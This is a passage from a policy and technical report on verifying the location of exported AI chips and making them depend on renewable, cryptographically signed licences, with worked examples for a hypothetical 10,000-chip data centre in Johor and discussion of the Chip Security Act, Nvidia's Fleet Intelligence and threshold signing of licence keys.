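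The calculation assumes that every chip must respond. If the regulator ignores missing responses, a smuggler can keep diverted chips offline, and the regulator can't tell them from chips under repair. The regulator therefore has to treat a missing response as a failed check until the operator accounts for the chip.

Chips that nobody has switched on yet are a bigger gap. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. A chip diverted on its way to Johor would never send its first reply. The regulator could require that reply within perhaps 60 days of delivery, but that is long enough to move a container to China.

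To limit false alarms, *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. Comparing chips in the same data centre should also help, because they share much of the same network route to Singapore. If all 10,000 slow down at once, the network is the likely cause, but if only 40 slow down by 20 ms, an inspector should check them in person.

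### Landmark networks and their cost

A single landmark can only place the chip somewhere within a circle around that landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must be where the circles overlap, so a second server in Kuala Lumpur would help to tell whether a chip is in Johor or elsewhere in Malaysia. The unsigned outline cites research that located computers in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and research that reached similar precision in the United States using 450. The outline's preferred method also still works when some landmarks are faulty or under an attacker's control.

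Estimates of the size and cost of a worldwide server network vary widely. R Street reports CSET's estimate as 39 to 500 servers, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also puts the number needed for good global accuracy below 500. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer attributes a higher estimate to IAPS of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The higher estimate seems to assume dedicated servers near the world's major data centres, and renting existing ones might cost much less.

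Even the higher figure is small next to the value of the chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 H100-class accelerators at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, so the most expensive network would cost as much per year as 500 chips. Two landmarks for the Johor site would cost about $5 per chip per year. These sums cover only the servers. The regulator would also have to pay people to investigate alarms, Nvidia would have to write and maintain the firmware, and operators would have to let the landmarks' messages through their firewalls.

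### CSET's assessment

The most thorough public study so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen. They judged each method of finding a chip by four criteria:

- Verifiability: can the regulator confirm the claimed location independently?
- Accuracy: is the result precise enough to show a diversion?
- Security: does it hold up against an owner who is trying to cheat?
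- Repeatability: can the regulator check again, and keep checking?

In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Feldgoise listed the methods they compared: physical inspections, inspections of chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory-management tools, and geolocation by satellite, network or timing. Only physical inspections and timing-based geolocation, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Video inspections, for example, are hard to secure because an operator could stage a walk through the data centre or, as IAPS suggests, generate a fake one with AI.

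To compare the two remaining methods, inspections and timing, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than timing. This result is strong for the range of assumptions they tried, but no simulation can determine how often smugglers would defeat a check that nobody has yet used against them.

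CSET therefore recommends timing as the main method, with inspectors following up on the leads. A timed check can run every day but may be wrong because of the network, while an inspection is slow but settles whether the chip is there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they can get into the building. In Johor, access depends on the Malaysian government as well as the operator.

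The researchers also worry about who would run the system. At first, they would let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. After a trial period, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, could decide whether to mandate one. The researchers say a single body should know where every chip is supposed to be, even after it has changed hands several times. They also say a third party certified by BIS should operate the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. In the Johor sale, for example, Nvidia would be producing evidence against its own customers if it ran the landmarks.

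CSET cautiously favours location checks. It calls their cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects them to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Some export-controlled chips have no trusted execution environment to protect the signing key. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays CSET's figures from Tech Times, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, too coarse to separate neighbouring data centres. Timing also cannot show who is using a chip over the internet.

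Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the checks would deter. But the potential gain is large. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If location checks stopped even 1% of that flow, they would keep more than 2,000 chips a year out of China. Together, those chips would cost several times as much as the landmarks.

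### The Chip Security Act

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security created a special authorisation for data-centre operators abroad who could verify that their chips had not left the approved country, and named delay-based verification as one possible method. The authorisation was part of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. The Trump administration dropped the rule, but its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to explore location verification.

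Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members followed with their own version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a bill that would require "chip security mechanisms" in high-performance AI chips before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

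The bill does not require timing, so it could become law without anyone timing chips in Johor. Newsroom America lists three ways to comply: facility inspections, attestations by the company, and signals from the chip. "Attestation" here apparently means a company's own statement, which is much weaker than a signed report from hardware. Faisal (2026) similarly writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the Commerce Department could require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, but CSET found that inventory tools are not secure enough to rely on.

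After 18 months of slow progress, the Chip Security Act moved quickly in December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it to the annual defence policy bill, shortly before senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), described this as Scott's first signal of support. By 9 December the House's final version of the defence bill included the Act, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

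The same package includes two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also cover Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centres. This bill would probably make location checks more important, because a stricter ban increases what smugglers can earn. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

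### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company will also continue to visit customers' sites. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

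If the Johor operator rents out its accelerators, the new requirement would probably apply to it. The operator may have little choice anyway. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports that US rules issued in November require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped customers get approval. He added that honest customers now face another layer of compliance.

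EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says Fleet Intelligence uses server data and communication delays to assess whether a chip is where it should be, so the software appears to contain at least part of the timing method. Its value as evidence depends on details that Nvidia has not announced. An operator who controls the server can falsify the data it collects about itself, and can also study and modify the software because it is open source. A signature from the GPU and a delay measured by an independent landmark would be much harder to fake.

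The announcement also omits a start date, a list of chips and any penalty for refusing. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports the tool's signed reports only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The demonstration relied on the H100's ability to produce signed reports for confidential computing, so the restriction may be due more to Nvidia's choice of what to support than to a limit of the older hardware.

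### Objections and replies

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that chip tracking is untested and perhaps infeasible. Representative Bill Foster's account of Nvidia's private view contradicts this. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article of 12 November, quotes Foster's paraphrase of the company's reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this".

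Other evidence also makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* cites two people with direct knowledge who say that Google already tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centres, and Nvidia decided to require a location tool less than three weeks after Foster's interview. However, location checks are still "untested" against an owner who wants to mislead the tracker, since Google is tracking its own property and the H100 demonstration did not involve such an owner.

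The bill's deadline is also disputed, because it allows 180 days after enactment and major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. James Petrie, the security researcher who designed embedded off-switches, replied in Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, and IAPS estimated that the work could take as little as six months. Six months seems plausible for firmware on recent chips, but it would be much too optimistic for signing circuits that can resist physical attack.

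R Street objects that the scheme would give hackers two new targets. One is the trusted execution environment, which would gain a network path that R Street argues would defeat its purpose. The other is the network of landmarks, which attackers could overload with traffic. The unsigned outline answers part of this. The accelerator needs no network connection of its own, because the main processor can carry its signed messages, and landmarks spread over many providers and regions would be expensive to overload for long. R Street's claim about the environment's purpose also seems too strong, since these environments already answer outside challenges whenever a cloud customer asks for attestation. But new firmware can contain new flaws, and the history of TrustZone is a reason to keep the location code very small.

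R Street also suggests that a smuggler could put chips where the location estimate is ambiguous. This is a real problem near China's borders but a minor one in Johor, because the landmark there is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill does not match how companies build, deploy and move chips. CSET's proposal to have one body track each chip through every resale would partly address this. It would work only if owners reported their sales, though if a chip suddenly responded from a new distance, the regulator would have a reason to ask why.

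The industry's commercial worry is that foreign buyers will distrust chips that report to the US government and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Supporters reply that timing reveals only a chip's approximate location and none of the customer's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that says the bill does not require a kill switch or geofencing (a mechanism that limits a chip by its location). The clause may reassure buyers, but it also limits what the regulator gains. If accelerator 4,117 responds from Shenzhen or stops responding, the Act would help the regulator notice but would not stop the chip from working.

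## Making a chip depend on a renewable licence

If accelerator 4,117 fails its location check, the regulator will want to switch it off, but Petrie points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. A renewable licence makes the chip stop by default, so no signal is needed. The regulator renews the licence only while the chip passes its checks, and a chip that fails stops when its current licence runs out.

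### The licence protocol

A renewal for accelerator 4,117 would go like this:

1. The chip generates a nonce and sends it to the regulator with its identity, through the operator's computers.
2. The regulator looks up the chip in its registry and decides whether to renew. It can insist on a recent attestation report and a successful location check first.
3. The regulator signs a short message containing the chip's identity, the nonce and an allowance, which is the amount of work the chip may do.
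4. The chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key, and checks that the identity and the nonce are its own.
5. The chip adds the allowance to a counter and discards the nonce.
6. The counter goes down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

Each part of the message prevents a different kind of cheating:

| Part of the licence | What the operator could do without it |
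|---|---|
| Signature | Write its own licences |
| Chip identity | Copy one chip's licence to the other 9,999 |
| Nonce | Use the same licence again, or save up licences for later |
| Allowance | Run the chip for ever on one licence |

The signature helps only if the operator cannot replace the regulator's public key with its own, so the chip must store that key in memory that nobody can rewrite or in firmware that the maker has signed.

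A long random nonce helps tie a licence to one chip, as the chip identity does, because two chips will almost never generate the same nonce. If each chip instead numbers its licences 1, 2, 3 and so on, the licence must also include the chip's identity. Otherwise, licence 40 for one chip would also work on every other chip that had reached 40.

The chip accepts a licence only for its current nonce, so the operator can't collect a year's worth of licences in advance and store them on a disk. The operator could still load a licence, immediately request another, and build up a large allowance inside the chip. To prevent this, either the regulator has to limit how often it renews the licence or the chip has to limit how much allowance it holds.

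### Why the chip counts cycles

The simplest licence would expire on a set date, but an accelerator cannot reliably keep time while switched off, and its operator could give it a false time.

A chip can limit a licence by counting its own clock cycles, the regular electrical pulses that keep its circuits in step. The sample licence in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, that lasts about 7.7 days, and a 30-day licence would need about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles. If the operator slows the chip down, the licence lasts longer but allows the same number of cycles.

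Petrie chose cycles over measures such as energy or data transfers partly because every AI chip can count cycles, and partly because the count is close to a measure of running time, which is easy to write regulations about. AI chips also probably have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. But a cycle counter treats all work alike, so telling a prohibited training run from ordinary use takes a more complicated meter.

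### RAND's offline licensing

Gabriel Kulp and six co-authors at RAND proposed "offline licensing" in January 2024, the same month that CNAS proposed similar "operating licenses". The scheme is offline because the chip checks each licence itself, without a permanent connection to the regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme's components as licences, meters and throttling.

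The meter could record running time, energy, arithmetic operations, data sent to memory or several of these. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for most of them, so a designer could add logic that compares a counter with the limit in the licence. This would be the cheapest kind of meter, but Ansari also considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging. Metering several quantities would help, because if an attacker interfered with one meter, its readings would no longer match the others. The chip would then have to respond to the mismatch, for example by cancelling the rest of the licence.

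The chip might throttle only some functions, such as memory transfers, or everything it does. In RAND's version, a GPU whose licence has expired falls back to 1% of its normal performance. All 10,000 Johor chips together would then do the work of 100, which is too little to justify smuggling them, but an honest operator could still run tests and load a new licence. A complete stop would be slightly safer for the regulator but much worse for an operator whose renewal was merely late.

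O'Gara, Kulp and their co-authors leave important questions open, including how well existing secure-boot technology would protect the scheme and how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips. RAND's proposal is therefore better seen as a framework than a finished design.

### A licence in firmware

In a 2024 paper, Petrie looks for the simplest version of offline licensing that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. The chip must check the maker's signature on its firmware, block a return to older firmware, and have some permanent memory that the owner can't easily change. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documentation that the H100 has all three features.

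This design identifies each licence by a number and does not normally use a nonce. When the chip starts, and whenever its allowance runs out, the firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks that:

- the licence names this chip;
- the licence number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before;
- the allowance is reasonable, and in particular not negative;
- the regulator's signature is valid.

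If the licence is valid, the firmware records the licence number, adds the allowance to the meter and lets the chip work. Otherwise it displays an error and blocks all computation. The operator can store several licences on the chip to avoid interruptions. An operator with an air-gapped data centre could request licences by email.

The disadvantage of storing licences is that a smuggling firm could stockpile six for each chip, ship the chips to China and run them there until the licences ran out. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue new licences only after receiving a signed report that the chip has used its old ones. This would limit the firm to the few licences the regulator had allowed it to hold.

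Recording the used numbers is also difficult. Ordinary flash memory can be rolled back to an earlier state. Fuses avoid this problem, but Petrie thinks an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If a chip has no suitable memory, it can send the regulator a request containing a random nonce each time it starts.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six months, although he cautioned that this was hard to judge without non-public details of the chips. He thought that, in the best case, chips could be running the firmware within a year.

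For comparison, he cites the limits that Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, which were probably harder to build because they had to recognise a particular kind of work. But within weeks of introducing them, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed them from one model of graphics card. A similar mistake in licensing firmware could be permanent for chips whose owners refused the next update.

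For the Johor sale, Nvidia could load the firmware and block older versions before shipping. For chips already abroad, Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law, or that owners who refuse it could lose their warranty or favourable treatment in future export applications. These incentives would work on a large cloud company but probably not on a smuggler, who has no warranty to protect.

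The firmware design is least convincing in how it makes the chip stop. Petrie lists attacks that bypass the comparison between meter and allowance or disable the halting mechanism, and says the defences against disabling it depend on the implementation. He accepts that physical attacks could defeat the system, but expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without attacking a real implementation.

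### Thousands of small off-switches

In the firmware design, one program controls whether the chip may work, so an attacker only has to defeat that program. Petrie's 2025 design instead embeds thousands of small "security blocks" among the ordinary circuits throughout the chip. Each block independently generates nonces, checks licences and keeps its own allowance.

Each block also performs a simple task that the chip needs. For example, a block might route data, sending it left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. When its allowance reaches zero, the block stops routing, and the chip's results are wrong or never arrive. The owner can't cut the blocks out, because that would also remove the routing. To use the chip without a valid licence, the owner would have to defeat most or perhaps all of the blocks without disrupting the tasks they perform.

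The blocks are small. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, and the random number generator can need as few as 70. Since an H100 has 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up

(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once a designer adds protection against voltage disturbances and leaking secrets. This may be right, but it isn't a serious objection to the design, because blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5% of the chip.

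The main version of the block stores no secrets. Checking a signature needs only the regulator's public key, which the maker builds permanently into the circuits. An attacker who photographs every transistor, or measures the chip's power consumption while it checks a licence, learns nothing that would help forge one. Ansari's warning about attacks that infer secrets from power consumption applies mainly to other versions, which hold secret keys.

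Voltage disturbances are a threat to every version, because they may cause a block to accept a false licence. Suppose a single disturbance fools each block 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it fools 1,000 blocks at once is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. The attacker can try again, and blocks that have accepted a false licence may keep working in the meantime, so Petrie suggests adding detectors that reset a block's allowance when they sense an attack. He would also have the blocks make their checks at random times, so that no single disturbance could catch them all.

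The calculation fails if the blocks share a flaw. An attacker who found a mistake in the signature circuit could use it on all of them, because they would all be copies of the same design. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block:

- One kind replaces the random number generator with a licence counter in fuses. An attacker might interfere with the voltage that writes the fuses, so this kind has a weakness of its own.
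- Another uses a secret key that the block shares with the regulator, in case quantum computers become able to forge today's public-key signatures.
- A third uses no cryptography. The factory gives each block 10,000 secret random bits, and a copy goes to the regulator. For each monthly licence, the block asks for 50 of those bits, chosen at random.

The third kind gradually reveals its secret. Petrie allows for 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 of the 10,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded all of these licences would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and would have to guess the rest, which takes up to 2²⁵ attempts. If the block allows one attempt per second, guessing would take up to about a year and would unlock one block for a month.

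Using so many blocks has disadvantages. If one faulty block can spoil the chip's results, 10,000 blocks that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing would ruin about 1% of the chips. Designers can add spare parts and test for faults, as they do with other components, but the blocks would still complicate the physical layout. They would also have to cover every useful route through the chip, or an attacker could rearrange a program to avoid them.

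Operators may also worry that a chip could leak secrets through its nonces. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces at a time. Nonces and encrypted secrets both look like random data, so the operator of an air-gapped data centre could not easily tell them apart. Ten kilobytes is far too little to hold a large model, but more than enough for an encryption key.

Switching a chip off sets the allowance in every block to zero. The main version also has no permanent memory to store a nonce, so a licence that the operator saved before the shutdown should not work afterwards. A smuggler who unplugged a chip in Johor and plugged it in again in Shenzhen would need a new licence from the regulator. The firmware design also cancels a partly used licence when the chip loses power, but any unused licences would still work in Shenzhen.

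### How the designs compare

| | RAND's offline licensing | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development time | 18 months to four years, by CNAS's estimate for a similar hardware scheme | About six months | Years, because it needs a new chip design |
| Chip area | Some extra logic to connect meters to the licence | None | About 0.5% for 10,000 blocks |
| Chips already sold | Probably not, if it needs new logic | Yes, if owners install the update | No |
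| Adversary | An owner who does not attack the hardware physically | Careless resellers, and smugglers without specialised equipment | A secret project with $1 billion, and possibly a state |

The last row describes what the designers intend and expect, and independent testers would have to confirm it. The comparison in the table favours starting with firmware and moving to hardware later. CNAS recommended this sequence in 2024 and proposed early licensing firmware for chips going to places with a high risk of diversion, which would include Johor.

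Petrie argued that starting with firmware would also make the later change easier, because the legal rules and the approval process would stay the same. This seems right for the approval process, but the licences would change considerably. A chip with 1,000 blocks needs 1,000 licences, each matching a different nonce. Renewing every licence once for the 10,000 Johor chips would require 10 million signatures, so the regulator would need automatic signing. Whoever holds the signing key would therefore have to connect it to a system that runs all day.

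### Chips that already need permission

Academic researchers have worked on a related problem, called hardware metering, since the early 2000s. A company that designs chips often pays a manufacturer to make them, and wants to stop it from secretly making and selling extra copies. In active hardware metering, the designer adds a lock to the circuits so that no chip works when it leaves the production line. Tiny manufacturing differences give each chip a different starting state. The manufacturer sends a reading of that state to the designer, who calculates the code that unlocks that particular chip.

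This is very close to the first half of a licence, since a distant party decides whether each chip may start working. However, the designer usually unlocks a chip only once, and its later owner needs no further permission. In the 2010s researchers also showed that someone with the circuit's layout and one unlocked chip could use ordinary logic-solving software to calculate the key for many of the locking schemes then known. Those schemes hid a secret in the circuits, which a chip that checks signatures doesn't need to do, although an owner might still bypass the check.

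Intel On Demand is a better precedent for a scheme in commercial use. Intel sold fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable server processors with some features switched off, and customers could pay to switch them on through either a one-time activation or metered use. *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022), a set of changes to Linux by an Intel engineer, describes how activation worked. Software first wrote a key certificate to permanent memory inside the processor, then supplied a token for a particular feature. The processor used the certificate to check the token and, if it was genuine, changed its own configuration. The feature became fully available after a restart.

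Under the instructions in Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand*, a customer's administrators read each processor's protected identification number, download an activation key and upload it through the server's management page. For customers who paid by use, the processor could also produce a certificate of its meter readings. Intel On Demand therefore combined signed permissions, chip identities and metering in processors on general sale.

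On Demand gave customers much less reason to attack it than a licence for the Johor chips would. It controlled extra features, such as circuits for speeding up data transfers and encryption, and the main processor worked without them. A customer who defeated it would have gained a few features that were for sale anyway, which would hardly have justified spending millions of dollars on an attack. Even if On Demand had survived in the market, that would have been little evidence that a licence could withstand a smuggler.

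Intel seems to have discontinued On Demand. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel has removed most of the documents about it from its website. Intel archived the supporting software on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors do not have the feature. Ansari's taxonomy, which appeared in April 2026, still repeated RAND's description of On Demand as commercially viable.

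Customers objected because the circuits were already in the processors they had bought, and they felt that Intel was charging them twice. An earlier Intel scheme, for the Pentium G6950, worked similarly. The objections suggest that buyers dislike hardware that needs the seller's permission, not that the technology failed. The Johor operator would have a stronger complaint, since it would lose the whole chip, not just an optional feature. It might still agree if the alternative was an export ban.

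### How long a licence should last

Suppose each licence lets a Johor chip run for 30 days. If the renewals are spread evenly, the regulator handles about 333 a day. Now suppose it discovers a serious violation just after renewing every chip, and refuses all further renewals. The operator can still use

10,000 chips × 30 days × 24 hours = 7.2 million chip-hours.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly what an H100 sustains in training, that comes to

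7.2 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. A refusal to renew the licence at the worst moment would leave the operator with about enough computing power to train a model at that threshold from scratch, if every chip worked on it. With newer, faster chips, the operator could do more.

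Three-day licences would reduce this to 720,000 chip-hours and about 10²⁴ operations, but they need ten times as many renewals and make outages much more expensive. The comparison below assumes that chips renew at the last moment, that their renewals are evenly spread except in the worst case, and that an hour of a chip's time is worth $2:

| | 30-day licences | 3-day licences |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals per day | 333 | 3,333 |
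| Work possible after a refusal, worst case | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
| Work possible after a refusal, average case | 5 × 10²⁴ operations | 5 × 10²³ operations |
| Chips that stop during a one-day outage | 333 | 3,333 |
| Cost of a one-day outage | 4,000 chip-hours, or $8,000 | 40,000 chip-hours, or $80,000 |
| Cost of a five-day outage | 100,000 chip-hours, or $200,000 | 840,000 chip-hours, or $1.7 million |
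| Licences per chip in five years | 61 | 608 |

An outage here means any period when chips can't renew their licences, such as when the regulator's signing service has failed or someone has cut a cable. The actual losses could be much higher for a large training run, because a few stopped chips can hold up all the rest. With 30-day licences, one of the 10,000 chips would need renewal about every four minutes, and with three-day licences about every 26 seconds. Even a short outage could therefore interrupt a run that used them all.

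The operator would avoid this by renewing early. If every chip always had at least two days of allowance left, a two-day outage would stop none of them. But the operator could also use those two days after the regulator refused a renewal. The chip receives no new licence whether the regulator has refused or its server is down, so any protection against outages also delays enforcement. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough, perhaps several days, to restore communication some other way, such as by satellite or by carrying the licences in on a storage device. A missed renewal would also do less damage if the chip slowed down instead of stopping completely.

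In the firmware design, short licences could also use up the chip's spare fuses. If each licence uses one fuse bit, three-day licences would need 608 bits over five years, but Petrie expects existing chips to have only tens or hundreds to spare. Every restart uses another licence, because the chip loses its remaining allowance. Once the fuses ran out, even an honest operator's chip could not accept another licence. Thirty-day licences would need only 61 bits over the same period, plus one for each restart, which is much more likely to fit.

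The best period also depends on what the regulator is worried about. If the main danger is smuggling, a 30-day licence may be short enough, provided the chip loses both its allowance and any saved licences when somebody unplugs it. A smuggler would then have to keep the chip powered all the way to China to use the remaining days. If the main danger is harmful training inside the Johor data centre, the licence period matters a great deal, because the chips stay plugged in. A regulator could reasonably start with 30 days and move to three for an operator that had failed an inspection, since the allowance is a number in the next licence.

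### The 2026 feasibility ratings

Ansari places most of these mechanisms in the category "requires R&D", which means that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The relevant ratings are:

| Mechanism | Rating | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation with a renewable licence | Near-term on existing commercial hardware; requires R&D against a hostile state | Chips already have a root of trust and signed reports, but not enough protection from an owner with physical access |
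| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D | Useful counters exist, but no functional prototype of a secure meter |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D | A detailed design exists, but new hardware takes years to build and spread |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically | Many states would not accept another country's power to disable their chips |
| Compute licensing | Deployable now as a reporting rule; requires R&D in hardware | The EU already sets a legal threshold, but chips do not enforce it |

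The ratings depend heavily on the adversary. They have no separate entry for Petrie's firmware licence, but it relies on features the H100 already seems to have, so the near-term rating probably fits it best if the attacker is a careless reseller. The firmware would need much more work before a regulator could rely on it against a state.

Ansari also cites CNAS's estimate that these mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would need another four years to become sufficiently widespread. During those five and a half to eight years, most accelerators in use would not have them. This delay matters less for a single sale like the one in Johor, where the regulator can make the new hardware a condition of export and needs only 10,000 chips. The regulator would still have to wait for the mechanisms to be developed, or accept a firmware licence in the meantime.

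## Deciding who may sign, and limiting abuse of the power

A Johor accelerator will run for anyone who can give it a valid licence, so the regulator's private signing key is worth far more to a smuggler than the secrets of any one chip. A thief with a copy of the key could license stolen accelerators for years. The regulator can stop all 10,000 chips within about a month by not signing new licences.

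Signing should be difficult, to prevent forged licences, but it should also be difficult for anyone to block a signature, to prevent wrongful shutdowns.

### The smart-meter warning

Sastry and his co-authors cited *Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) on the security risks of remote enforcement. At the time of that paper, energy companies in the United States and Europe were starting to install hundreds of millions of smart electricity meters, each with a switch that could cut off a household remotely. In the paper's hypothetical worst case, an attacker takes over the central control system, orders tens of millions of meters to cut the power, and then changes their cryptographic keys so that the supplier cannot undo the order. Electricians would have to bypass the meters by hand, and replacing them would take years. The scenario shows why control of the keys matters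 more than the "off" command.

The Johor licence is safer in one respect, because it has no "off" command. A thief with the licence key can only add to a chip's allowance. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to destroy the key, keep the regulator from signing until the allowances ran out, or take control of firmware updates. The last is closest to the meter attack. One malicious update could halt every chip that installed it and replace the regulator's public key with the attacker's. Firmware signing therefore needs at least as much protection as licence signing.

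Several of Anderson and Fuloria's remedies would also suit chips. They suggested 14 days' notice before a meter moved to prepayment, so that an attack would become obvious before it took effect, and they noted that prepayment meters commonly hold a small emergency reserve. They rejected an unlimited emergency "on" switch because criminals would use it to avoid paying. The Johor operator could abuse such a switch in the same way, but a one-time reserve of a few days per chip would be of little use to a smuggler.

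### Who could hold the key

A single regulator, such as the US export-control agency BIS, is the simplest choice of signer. It could act quickly on a failed location check, and everyone would know who was responsible for a refusal to sign. But the operator, its customers and the Malaysian government would depend on one foreign agency's judgement and computer security. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read the emails of US officials, including the commerce secretary, whose department contains BIS.

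The chip's maker could sign instead, or could administer renewals that the regulator authorises, as Sastry and colleagues suggested. Anderson and Fuloria saw a strong argument for giving meter makers the main key, since the makers needed one for software upgrades anyway, but asked whether the makers would accept the liability. Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, because it would have to refuse its own customers. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded at the December hearing that smugglers were getting machines with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia itself had followed the export rules.

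Nvidia would keep its power over the chips even if a regulator held the licence key, because it could still sign firmware that ignored licences or rejected them all. To prevent this, the chip would have to require a second signature on firmware, as Caliptra allows.

The remaining option is to require several parties to sign together. For the Johor chips, the five key holders might be BIS, a Malaysian agency, Nvidia, an independent auditor and an international body, and any three of them together could issue a licence.

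### How a group signs

In the simplest method, a multisignature, each holder has its own key and the chip counts signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes this for firmware updates. The chip hashes the update, ignores signatures from unknown signers, counts each signer only once, and accepts the update once it has k valid signatures from the n authorised holders. The chip could check a licence the same way.

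A threshold signature looks to the chip like an ordinary signature from one key, but no holder has the whole key. The idea comes from geometry. Two points determine a straight line, and three points with different x-values determine a parabola of the form a + bx + cx². Suppose the private key is 7, and the holders' shares are points on the curve

f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

The five shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 15, f(3) = 22, f(4) = 31 and f(5) = 42, and the key is f(0). The first three holders could recover it by calculating

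3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7

Any other three holders could do so with different multipliers. Two holders learn nothing useful, because a parabola can be drawn through their two points and any possible key. Real schemes use very large numbers and remainders, as in the RSA example.

The holders can also sign without ever putting the key together. In one common family of signatures, the signer multiplies the key by a number calculated from the message. If that number is 4, the group needs 4 × 7 = 28. The first three holders multiply their own shares by 4 and send in 40, 60 and 88, and anyone can combine these:

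3 × 40 − 3 × 60 + 88 = 28

In practice each holder also adds a random mask. Otherwise an eavesdropper could divide 40 by 4 and learn the first share.

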